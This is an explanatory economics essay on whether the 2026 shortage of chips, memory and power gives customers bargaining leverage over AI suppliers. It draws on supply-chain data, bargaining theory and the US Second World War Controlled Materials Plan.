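# Whether a shortage of computing power gives buyers leverage over AI suppliers

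## Who buys from whom, and what leverage means

Companies that sell artificial intelligence depend on processing chips, memory and electricity for data centers, all of which ran short in 2026. The shortage could strengthen a customer's bargaining position, since a seller that struggles to get supplies seems vulnerable. It could also weaken that position, because a seller without enough computing power for all its customers can lose one with little harm. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing who sells what to whom, and what the parties could do to each other.

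AI suppliers sell *compute*, the processing capacity of AI chips in working data centres. They usually charge for it by the chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. A company that signs a compute deal buys reserved time on chips, with network bandwidth and storage, rather than a building, as Axios explains in *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*.

### The chain from factory to customer

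Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. High-performance computing, a category somewhat wider than AI, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC's own suppliers include the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuits. The main memory makers are Samsung Electronics and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They make DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast kind of DRAM that sits beside an AI chip.

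Chip designers buy manufacturing from the foundry and memory from the memory makers, then sell finished accelerators, which are chips for AI work. Nvidia is by far the largest designer. Many of its chips go to *compute providers*, which rent out computing power. These include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller specialists such as CoreWeave. *AI developers* such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from the providers, train models and sell access to them. Businesses, public bodies and private subscribers pay for the resulting AI services. *AI supplier* means any seller in this chain, from TSMC to OpenAI.

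Almost every firm in the middle of the supply chain is both a buyer and a seller. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, $60.1 billion of it to the biggest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). By the end of that quarter it had committed to $390 billion of purchases from its own suppliers, up from $119 billion six months before, and it attributed the latest rise mainly to multiyear deals for memory. Nvidia also holds $109.7 billion of stakes in other companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026).

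Because of ties like these, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the trade as a network rather than a line. The researchers used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or owns whom from some 13,000 public documents, and about 4,500 organisations remained after filtering. The network contains loops. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its own users. Nvidia holds a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and sells it chips. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI and is exploring using Mistral's models in its own products.

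Cen and colleagues also scored each organisation by how far upstream it sits, counting only ties in which one party supplies the other. TSMC scored highest. The United States, India, American federal agencies and the US military scored lowest, and Uber and Salesforce were among the companies near them. The score is rough because it reflects how often public documents mention a deal, regardless of its value, and because the search began from 36 model developers. It also leaves out regulation, so a government that looks like the most dependent buyer may control an export licence or building permit that a supplier at the top needs.

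Rivals rent from each other as well. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Meta rents from Google, even though it has its own chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at that time, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI calls its figures for the developers tentative, but it is clear enough that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

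### How many sellers there are at each link

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A single seller scores 10,000, and ten equal sellers score 1,000. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI trade, mostly from 2025 market shares. The foundry row uses newer shares from the market research firm TrendForce, reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The DRAM row uses newer shares from Counterpoint Research, reported in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The same calculation gives a minimum for accelerators.

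| Link | Largest share | Index | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet scanners | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging (joining processor and memory) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Accelerators | one firm, about 86% | at least 7,400 | Akimitsu |
| Foundries, all chips | TSMC, 72.5% | about 5,300 | The Tribune, second quarter 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | one firm, about 57% | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
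| DRAM of all kinds | Samsung, 38% | about 2,800 | The Korea Times, third quarter 2026 |
| Cloud services | top three, 63% | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
| Use of AI models | one firm, 19% | about 1,150 | Akimitsu, July 2026 |

The runners-up are far behind among foundries, where Samsung has 5.9% of the market and the Chinese company SMIC has 5.4%. They are much closer in DRAM, where SK hynix has 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%.

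The figures in the bottom two rows are the least reliable. Akimitsu took the model figure from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) drew about 66% of the activity there in July 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to what banks or ministries buy. The cloud figure covers all cloud services, and Epoch AI's estimate that Google alone owned a quarter of AI compute suggests that the market for AI compute is more concentrated. Still, it is hard to dispute that customers choosing an AI model have more choice than chip designers, since they can try a dozen sellers, while a chip designer that wants the most advanced packaging has, in practice, only one.

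A high index does not by itself tell how much harm a seller could do, and Akimitsu adds a second quantity for this, the input's share of the buyer's costs. If C is the unit cost of a product, p the price of an input and θ the input's share of that cost, then

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta$$

or in words, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times 1%. An input that makes up a hundredth of the cost of a chip can double in price and add about 1% to the chip. Gallium, a metal of which China produces 99% of the primary supply, accounts for less than that. But a chip that needs gallium cannot exist without it, so the danger lies in losing the supply altogether. Compute is the opposite case. Hardware dominates the full cost of running an AI model, so a developer feels a rise in the price of chips at once and would also stop without them.

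### Why more cannot be made quickly

High prices normally bring more supply. How fast depends first on *spare capacity*, the extra output that existing plants could quickly produce. TSMC has almost none left. The Tribune reports that its 3- and 5-nanometre lines, the advanced ones that serve AI, were fully used in the second quarter of 2026. The semiconductor commentator Lu Hsing-chih, in 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026), estimates that TSMC raised output in 2026 partly by running its plants harder, at about 96% of capacity and close to 100% by the end of the year. TSMC cannot repeat that increase once its plants are full. For 2027 he expects it to need at least 20% more wafer capacity and to spend $93 billion or more on plant and equipment, up from $62 billion in 2026. This is one analyst's forecast, and it is well above the consensus he cites.

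The shortage is easier to see in memory. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly five times its level a year earlier, while the quantity shipped grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint's figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to start production until 2028.

No dominant seller is responsible for the electricity shortage. Akimitsu notes that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. A new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and may use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

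### What counts as leverage

*Leverage* is the ability to get better terms or a change of conduct by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. A seller can withhold goods, a buyer can withhold money, and a government can withhold a permit. An *embargo* is a refusal to sell, by a supplier or its government, such as China's 2024 ban on gallium exports to the United States. A *boycott* is a refusal to buy, by one buyer or many together. Both terms apply whether or not the other side gives way.

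The threat has to be credible, and that depends on each party's *outside option*, the best it can get if the deal fails. Buyers try to improve theirs. Apple has reportedly lobbied the Trump administration for permission to use memory from CXMT (Herald Business, *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share*, 2026). That permission would help Apple in its talks with Samsung even if Apple never bought a CXMT chip.

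*Better terms* means better price, quantity or priority. Priority matters because in a shortage sellers often resort to *allocation*, deciding by rule or choice, and not by price alone, who gets the scarce good. Large cloud companies order Nvidia's chips years ahead partly to hold their place. Buyers did get something on price in long-term memory contracts. About half of all DRAM purchases come under contractual price ceilings, according to TrendForce figures reported in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. SK hynix signed such contracts earlier than its rivals and so gained less from the price rally. These contracts may not show much leverage, though, because the ones that Herald Business describes set price floors as well as ceilings, and so look at least as much like insurance for both sides.

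*Changed conduct* means a change in what a customer may use a model for, who gets access to it, or what policy a company or government follows, rather than in the bargain itself. This is probably harder to win than a discount. A discount costs the seller money on one account, while a new rule of use may apply to every account, and the seller may have reasons for the old rule that no amount of business would outweigh. So a buyer could have plenty of leverage over price and almost none over conduct, and evidence of one does not prove the other.

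### Two versions of the claim

People who think that the shortage gives customers power over AI suppliers may mean either of two things.

The *dependence version* holds that a supplier that depends on something scarce is vulnerable to pressure from any customer. This is partly reasonable, because a developer that has committed to billions of dollars of compute needs revenue to pay for it. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. "Dependencies create power", Cen and colleagues write, and AI developers have many dependencies. But it doesn't follow that any customer can press a supplier that depends on somebody else, since the people who pay for ChatGPT don't supply the chips that OpenAI needs.

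According to the *control version*, a buyer can put pressure on a supplier only by controlling the scarce resource. Akimitsu, drawing on the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, argues that whoever controls an input that no one else can supply controls the output that requires it. A buyer would then need chips, power or permits to withhold, because money alone would give it no leverage, or none that lasted. Several buyers in the network control such resources. Google, for example, buys Nvidia's chips, designs its own, and rents compute to its competitor Anthropic.

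Both versions are worded strongly enough to test against the record. The "any customer" version is wrong if customers with nothing scarce to offer pressed suppliers during shortages and failed. The "only by controlling" version is wrong if such customers succeeded. Both could be wrong if the outcome depended on something else, such as how long each side could hold out.

### Short of supplies or short of customers

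Some of the disagreement comes from the word "shortage", which can refer to chips or to customers. Suppose a compute provider has 1,000 chips, and a customer who rents 100 of them threatens to leave over the price. If customers want 1,300 chips in total, the provider can let that customer go and rent the chips to somebody on the waiting list. If they want only 800, losing the customer would raise the number of idle chips from 200 to 300, so the threat gives the customer more leverage. The example assumes that the next customer in line would pay as much as the one leaving, which may be false when the one leaving rents a tenth of the provider's chips.

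The two conditions can exist at the same time. Counterpoint's analysts told Herald Business that ordinary DRAM prices surged in the second quarter of 2026 while HBM prices fell from a year earlier, because the older HBM generation was getting cheaper and the next one was late. A single company can also move from one condition to the other. Nvidia expects $203 billion of its purchase commitments to fall in its fiscal year 2028, which begins in early 2027. If demand for accelerators weakened before the memory arrived, Nvidia would have the supplies it lacks today and would need customers for them.

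## What economic theory says a shortage does to a buyer's power

Most of the theory of buyer power dates from the decades after 1945, and much of it describes sellers who want more customers than they have. Some of the reasons it gives for buyers' power don't apply when the seller has a waiting list.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman separated two ways in which trade can strengthen a state. Through the supply effect, the state obtains goods it needs, such as materials for war. Through the influence effect, it gains a hold over its trading partner, because the partner would suffer if the trade stopped and so tries to avoid a break. The hold is stronger the more the partner gains from the trade and the longer and more painful the trade would be to replace. In the economist Barry Eichengreen's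 (2026) summary, a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption hurts the partner more than itself.

A buyer can have this kind of influence as easily as a seller. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany, which bought crops from south-eastern Europe that the growers would have struggled to sell elsewhere because there was a glut. If the crops had been scarce, the growers could have found other customers, and losing Germany would have hurt them much less.

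In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) addressed what he saw as an omission in his earlier work, arguing that the weaker partner usually attends far more closely to the relationship than the stronger one does and works harder to get out of it. Dependence would then erode over time, though this might take years. Apple's lobbying for permission to buy Chinese memory looks like such an effort.

In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith looked at markets inside one country and used the term *countervailing power* for the strength that buyers or suppliers build up in response to a strong firm on the other side of the market. The steel companies' power gave steelworkers a reason to organise a union, and big manufacturers' power gave shops a reason to combine into chains. The retailer Sears, Roebuck bought car tyres at 29% to 40% below the market price.

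Galbraith wrote that countervailing power only "operates when there is a relative scarcity of demand", a limit that matters more here than the theory itself. When buyers are plentiful, the seller need not give way to any of them, however large. The buyer's best hope may then be to join forces with the seller and divide the gains. Galbraith's example was wage bargaining in a boom, when a union and an employer can agree on a rise and pass the cost to customers, who cannot resist it either. Nvidia's stakes in its own customers resemble such a coalition.

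These passages appear in *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), a hostile review published in a Trotskyist journal. Vance criticized Galbraith for this limit, arguing that if inflation is the normal condition of the economy, a theory that fails during inflation explains very little. That is a reasonable complaint about a general theory of capitalism, but it does not dispute the claim about shortages, on which the two men agreed. A better objection is that Galbraith overstated that claim. A buyer's power might shrink a great deal in a shortage without disappearing, and how much is left depends on what the next customer would pay.

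The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, put the idea in its most general form. He objected to sentences such as "X is powerful", because a person may dominate one acquaintance and obey another. Power belongs to a relation between two parties, and it "resides implicitly in the other's dependency":

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

Emerson defined A's power over B as B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls the more easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the cost of doing so. Emerson gave the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson expected A to gradually start getting its own way, even though B has not changed. Similarly, a supplier that acquires a waiting list needs each existing customer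 less, so each has less power over it.

The equation also counts against the version of the claim based on dependence. OpenAI's need for chips gives power to Nvidia, but it gives none to a ChatGPT subscriber unless OpenAI also cannot replace the subscriber's money.

Emerson listed four ways the weaker party, B, can reduce its disadvantage. B can care less about what A provides, find other sources, make A value the relationship more, or form a coalition with the others who deal with A, which cuts off A's alternatives. People often use prestige for the third, since the giver loses little by offering it. In a shortage, the search for other sources tends to fail because no seller has spare capacity, but a customer can still learn to manage with less compute, and a famous one can still offer the prestige of its name. Emerson also treated power as a potential that becomes visible only when one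 side makes a demand and the other resists. A buyer who never made a demand may still have had power, so a historical record without disputes is hard to interpret. The experiments he reported tested conformity in groups, so they give little direct evidence that his scheme describes trade.

### The price with a queue and without one

Simple bargaining arithmetic can show how much power is left. A buyer values a unit of compute at 12, and the seller can make it for 2, so any price in between leaves both better off. Let *a* be what the buyer would gain by going elsewhere and *d* what the seller would gain by serving the next customer instead. In the simplest version of a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side gets the value of its outside option, and the two split whatever remains equally. At a price *p*,

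$$(12 - p) - a = (p - 2) - d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{12 + 2 + d - a}{2}$$

With no other buyer or seller, *a* and *d* are both zero and the price is 7. If a second customer appears who would pay 10, the seller could earn 8 from that customer, so *d* is 8 and the price rises to 11. The first buyer pays more than the second one offered because only the seller has an alternative. If the buyer could also get a unit elsewhere at 10, *a* would be 2 and the price would be 10. The extra 3 or 4 above the old price of 7 is a *scarcity rent*, the extra profit a seller earns because supply cannot meet demand at the old price.

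Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the effect of an outside option on the price depends on why the parties settle. If they settle for fear that talks will collapse, the formula should include what each would get after a collapse. If they settle because delay hurts them, and either may leave at will, an outside option matters only when it beats what the party would get from an equal split. For example, suppose an equal split gives a price of 7, at which the seller earns 5 a unit. If a second customer offered 6, the seller would earn only 4 by accepting, so a threat to sell to that customer would not be credible and the price would stay at 7. If the second customer offered 10, the seller would earn 8 by accepting, so the first buyer would have to match the offer and the price would be 10.

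If a buyer of 40 units walks away and the queue is long enough to take all 40 at 10, the seller's losses are as follows.

| How outside options work | Price, no queue | Price, queue at 10 | Seller's loss, no queue | Seller's loss, queue at 10 | Seller's loss, queue at 10, if the buyer also takes back its chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always count | 7 | 11 | 200 | 40 | 360 |
| They count only when they beat an equal split | 7 | 10 | 200 | 0 | 320 |

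If the buyer walks away, a seller without a queue loses its whole gain of 5 on each unit, while a seller with a queue loses only the difference between the buyer's price and the queue's price. Galbraith's claim that the buyer's power disappears is exactly right in the bottom row, where that difference is zero, and nearly right in the top row, where it is 1 a unit.

The last column describes a buyer that owns the chips on which the seller produces those 40 units. If this buyer leaves and takes its chips, the seller has nothing to sell to the queue. At a price of 10 it loses 8 on each unit, or 40 × 8 = 320 in total, which is more than it would lose if a customer left when there was no shortage. The shortage therefore makes the buyer's threat to stop buying almost useless but strengthens its threat to withdraw its chips. In the formula, *d* drops from 8 to 0, and the price returns to 7. The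 buyer's own outside option probably improves too, since it could rent the chips to somebody else. All this assumes that the seller cannot find replacement chips in time and that the buyer has not signed away the right to withdraw its own.

It isn't obvious which row suits compute better. If the two sides settle because delay hurts them, they split equally what a deal adds to their earnings during the talks. A provider can't store unused chip-hours, but it can rent its chips to others by the hour in the meantime, while a buyer with no other supply earns nothing. This difference pushes the price back towards 11. A buyer whose old contract has a year to run is in a much stronger position, because it can negotiate for months without losing anything.

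### When the queue is thin

A real waiting list rarely has unlimited customers willing to pay the same price. For example, a queue might take ten units at 10, ten more at 8, ten at 6 and ten at 4. The seller can replace a buyer of ten units at 10, so by the formula that buyer pays 11. To replace a buyer of 40, the seller must sell to the whole queue, at an average of 7 a unit. Its outside option is then worth only 5 a unit, and the price is 9.5. So even in a shortage, a buyer that is large compared with the queue may get better terms than a small one.

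Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, a survey of why large buyers pay less, credits this argument to Roman Inderst and Christian Wey. Economists have offered several others, but not all of them hold in a shortage. A large buyer may cost less to serve, for instance when one delivery to a warehouse replaces fifty to shops. That saving lasts through a shortage, but the resulting discount requires no threat, so it isn't evidence of leverage. A large buyer can also threaten to make the product itself. Google already designs its own AI chips, but a buyer that designs a chip still has to find a foundry with room to make it.

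Other explanations rely on rivalry between sellers. In Snyder's own model, suppliers who tacitly keep prices high find it hard to resist undercutting one another for a very large order, so they agree on a lower price for the largest buyers. Small buyers can create a similar temptation by pooling their orders and giving them all to one supplier. But a supplier gains from undercutting only if it has the capacity to fill the order. When every supplier is at full capacity, none has a reason to undercut, and a buyer may have no more leverage with five suppliers than with one.

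Another theory holds that large buyers get lower prices when the seller's costs rise with output. Each buyer negotiates separately and assumes that the seller's other deals will go through, so it bargains over the last units made. Suppose the last two units cost 3 and 4 to make and each is worth 12 to a buyer. A buyer of one unit bargains over the unit that costs 4, and an equal split of the gains gives a price of 8. A buyer of both bargains over an average cost of 3.5 and pays 7.75 a unit. In a 2007 laboratory test by Hans-Theo Normann, Bradley Ruffle and Snyder, size discounts appeared only when each additional unit added less to the total gains from trade, as the theory requires. Costs climb steeply when a plant runs near its limit, but this may not help large buyers in a shortage, because the model leaves out the unserved customers who weaken a buyer's position.

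The best-known field evidence comes from medicines. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Sara Ellison and Snyder, 2010) compared the wholesale prices that American drugstores and hospitals paid for antibiotics, some with a single maker and others with competing makers. Large drugstores got a modest discount, but only where makers competed. Hospitals paid much less than drugstores. Ellison and Snyder attributed this to hospitals' restrictive formularies, lists of approved drugs that let a hospital drop one maker's antibiotic in favour of another's. Snyder reports that large buyers of hospital services also obtained discounts only where suppliers competed.

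This is good evidence that buyers get leverage from a believable threat to refuse, not from size alone. It is not evidence about shortages, because an antibiotic maker can usually produce more pills. The drugstores failed to win discounts from single makers because they had no substitute, not because supply was short. But if large buyers got nothing from a monopolist that could easily have served everyone, they are unlikely to do better against one that is sold out. Snyder adds that a discount to an intermediary need not reach the final customer, and in some models it can even raise consumer prices. So a developer can't tell much about its own bill from a cloud company's good terms with Nvidia.

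### Money already spent

In the arithmetic above, the seller avoids spending the 2 if the deal fails. But much of the money may already be spent when the dispute starts, as when a provider has put up a building for one customer. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian (1978) worked through such a case in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. A printer installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the printer just breaks even. In another use, the press would bring in $1,000 a day.

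Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to a little over $2,500 a day and the printer will go on printing, because that covers its running costs and still earns it slightly more than the $1,000 it could get by leaving. Economists call this *hold-up*, and here it puts $3,000 a day at risk. But if a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the same service, the first can't push the price below that, and only $2,000 is at risk. The most a supplier can lose to hold-up is the difference between what its customer agreed to pay and what the next best customer would pay.

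A shortage narrows that gap. A developer gains little leverage by threatening to abandon a data centre built for it while other developers are waiting to move in. If demand falls, the developer's departure could cost the provider a great deal, even though the building and the contract are the same. Providers guard against this with *take-or-pay contracts*, which require the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it. If the provider can make the buyer pay, the buyer gains no leverage from threatening to leave until the term ends.

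Suppliers can also hold up buyers. A bank that has written its software around one developer's model would have to pay to rewrite it before switching, so the developer can raise its price by up to that cost. In a shortage, the bank may find no other supplier with room for it, even if it is willing to pay to switch.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian concluded that the more money is at risk, the more likely it is that the parties will merge, or that one will buy the asset, instead of relying on a contract. Their most famous example is General Motors' takeover of the body maker Fisher Body in 1926, but Ronald Coase argued in 2000 that no hold-up had taken place. Their reasoning does not depend on that one case, but the dispute suggests that companies may buy their suppliers for reasons other than avoiding hold-up.

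### How buyers behave when sellers ration

When sellers ration instead of charging what waiting buyers would pay, their rationing rule changes how buyers behave. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, 1997) studies a supplier that divides its stock in proportion to orders. Buyers who expect to receive only part of their order then order more than they need.

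The provider from the last section has 1,000 chips and, in this example, three customers who need 600, 400 and 300. If all three order honestly, the smallest gets about 231. If it orders 429 instead, it gets the 300 it needs, while the other two drop to about 420 and 280. They will probably learn to exaggerate too. If everyone orders 50% more than they need, total orders come to 1,950, and each customer gets the same number of chips as if all three had ordered honestly.

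The provider now sees orders for 950 chips when buyers need only 300 more. If it builds those 300, the other 650 orders disappear. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang counted this exaggeration among the reasons why orders vary more than sales further up a supply chain. It matters for bargaining because a seller with an inflated order book may refuse a customer it can't replace. Exaggerating carries little risk only where a buyer can cancel freely, so prepayments and take-or-pay terms make a queue much more believable.

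Sellers can also ration by past purchases. *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere, 1999) analyses a practice common among car makers, which give more of a popular model to the dealers who have sold the most cars. When demand is slow, dealers push for extra sales to get a larger share in the next shortage. The rule helps the supplier keep its capacity in use, but the competition for shares can leave dealers worse off.

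A rule like this makes it more expensive for a buyer to leave. Suppose a buyer of 40 units this year earns the right to buy 40 next year at 7 each, when the market price will be 10. Leaving would forfeit a saving of 40 × 3 = 120. A supplier that rations by loyalty gives up some of its scarcity rent, and in return its customers have a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Five tests for reading the cases

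These ideas reduce to five questions about any buyer in a shortage. A buyer should win very little if many others are waiting to buy and none of the other four answers favours it. If such buyers have won large concessions, that is evidence against the control version of the claim, which holds that only control of the scarce resource gives a buyer leverage.

1. Is there a queue behind the buyer? Its length matters only in comparison with the buyer's own size, and so does what the people in it would pay. Prepayments and rising prices for immediate delivery are better evidence of a real queue than a full order book.

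2. Can the buyer wait or substitute? It might have stocks, a contract still in force, a way to use less, or another supplier with room. The seller's patience counts too. As Galbraith put it in a passage that Vance reproduces, a strong bargaining position "requires ability to wait", and a seller with debts falling due may have less of that ability than its order book suggests.

3. Does the buyer control the scarce input? Ownership is not enough if the buyer has leased the input out for ten years, or if the seller can replace it within weeks. Withdrawing it also has a price, because the owner gives up whatever the seller was paying for it.

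4. Can buyers act together? With 1,000 chips and 1,300 wanted, a boycott has to take away 300 chips' worth of demand before a single chip stands idle. Keeping the boycott together is hard as well. Galbraith observed that farmers' selling cooperatives were weak because a farmer who stayed outside got a better price, while buying cooperatives did well because they could deny outsiders a share of the savings. A boycott in a shortage has the weakness of the selling cooperative, since any member who breaks ranks gets chips at once.

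5. Can the law compel the supplier? A government that can order a company to serve it first removes the company's option of selling to the next customer, and may fix the price as well. This works even when the queue is endless. It depends on the supplier, or something the supplier needs, being within the government's reach, and the supplier may still be able to delay or go to court. The law can also weaken buyers, for example when competition rules forbid them to bargain as a group.

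## Wartime allocation and early oil cut-offs, 1941 to 1967

A buyer that controls a scarce input and can use the law against its suppliers has the strongest position the five tests allow. The American government reached that position during the Second World War, but only after trying to manage with a weaker one. War production rose from 2% of national output in 1939 to 10% in 1941 and 40% in 1943, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, so no other customer was nearly as large. Yet in the summer of 1942 scores of production lines stopped for lack of materials, including many that the government had ordered into war work.

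### Why priority ratings failed

The government's first method was the priority rating, a grade attached to an order. Manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. The ratings, which began in 1940, were A, B and C, each with ten subdivisions. According to *Defensive War*, part of the government's own history of its war administration, a contractor with an A-rated order could put the same rating on any material it thought it needed, and nobody checked the total against the supply of steel. Officials also overused the top rating. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) argues that an official who gave it to every contract could not be blamed if one ran late. By November 1941 so many orders were rated A-1 that the government split the grade into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added AA and AAA above them.

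After Pearl Harbor, Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months. The military and other purchasing agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the whole economy had ever produced in a year. Manufacturers signed contracts even when their plants were full. In June 1942, as many as 130,000 applications for priority ratings reached Washington each week.

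Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel in a month, and ten contractors each hold a top-rated order for 15 tons. The mill must serve those ten first, but the rating doesn't determine which of them should go short, so the mill fills six orders, part of a seventh and none of the rest. *Defensive War* reports that a rating had become a "hunting license". Merchant ships took steel from the Navy, and rubber factories took valves from escort vessels. A rating was valuable only while it put an order ahead of most others. By issuing too many, the government made ratings less valuable to contractors and lost much of its ability to reward or punish them.

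In June 1942 the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of war industry, ordered about 30,000 metalworking plants to join the Production Requirements Plan. Each plant reported its stocks, orders and needs, and the Board decided how much metal the plant could buy over the next three months. Critics doubted that Washington could run so many plants. The Army had another reason to object, since the plan would have displaced the rating system the Army helped to run. The armed services wanted a share of each material to hand out to their own contractors, and they largely got it.

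### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board from the military side, built the new scheme from several rival proposals. British advisers flew over to help, because Britain already allocated steel. The Board announced the scheme as the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November 1942. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), it took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium.

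1. A company with a government contract drew up a bill of materials, which listed the metal in each tank or aircraft, including subcontracted parts and the metal lost as scrap. The agency that had placed the contract could also ask how many months before completion the metal had to arrive.

2. The agency added up these bills for its whole programme and told the War Production Board how much metal it needed. The Board called such agencies claimants. There were seven at first, including the War Department and the Navy, and fourteen by August 1943.

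3. The Board's Requirements Committee compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each claimant an allotment. The accounting rules in the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) were meant to ensure that no agency could overdraw.

4. The claimant cut its programme to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors. Each share carried an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, which identified the programme and the month.

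5. The contractor passed some of its allotment on to its subcontractors, and they passed shares on to theirs, until the numbers reached the mills with orders for metal.

6. The mills filled those orders and reported their shipments to the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

Some manufacturers sold standard products to many customers, so no single agency could speak for them. They got their allotments directly from the Board.

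The plan gave a purchasing agency leverage that money alone could not provide. A shipyard building escort vessels for the Navy might have preferred more profitable work, but the only steel it could get for the escorts was the Navy's allotment. If the yard refused the Navy's schedule, the Navy could give that allotment to another yard and leave the first with empty slipways. The yard could not simply sell the space to another customer, who would also need a steel allotment. In the bargaining arithmetic of the previous section, this lowers the seller's outside option from 8 towards 0.

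The hold extended beyond price to what a factory made, for whom and in what order. *Full Tide of War*, another part of the official history, compares the three metals to "a rudder" for the whole industrial economy. It also notes that main contractors gained power over their subcontractors, since they now decided how much metal each one received. The yard's one escape was that another claimant agency with its own steel might want the same slipway. The agencies competed, and the Board had to settle their disputes.

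Control of the metals did not extend to everything made from them, and for many programmes valves, motors and bearings were scarcer than steel. When a parts maker had more top-rated orders than it could fill, it had to take them in the order they arrived, so the Navy might receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the Army waited for something urgent. The Board already scheduled the output of some scarce components, such as machine tools and jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it extended this control under a general order. For the most critical group, a buyer needed the Board's approval to place an order. The law required the manufacturer to accept an approved order if the buyer met its usual price and terms, so the government didn't need to withhold anything to make it supply the parts.

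The agencies also behaved much as Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang's model predicts buyers will when they expect rationing. In the last quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. Some of the excess came from officers who feared running short, and some from attempts to get a bigger share after the expected cuts. The Board had already found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while other yards urgently needed it for escort vessels.

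### Whether the plan deserves its reputation

Many histories credit the plan with a production miracle. In the best-known account, the journalist Eliot Janeway points out that American munitions output nearly doubled, from about $30 billion in 1942 to just under $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this against monthly figures and found that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak in July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war output rose only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of that year.

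Landon-Lane and Rockoff also doubt that the metals were still scarce. Claimant agencies passed on only 93.2% of the carbon steel they were allotted in the third quarter of 1943. If contractors had been desperate for steel, they would hardly have let 7% of the allotment go unused. Steel production peaked in March 1944 and then fell because orders fell. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, later argued that the plan tried to exercise control too late, after the agencies had signed their contracts and the manufacturers were already looking for supplies.

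This is convincing evidence that the plan did not cause the surge in output, but less convincing evidence that allocation did nothing. The plan was public eight months before it became compulsory, and monthly totals can't rule out that some agencies trimmed their orders in anticipation. The government was also cutting its programmes to a feasible size, which shortened the queue before the allotments began. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November.

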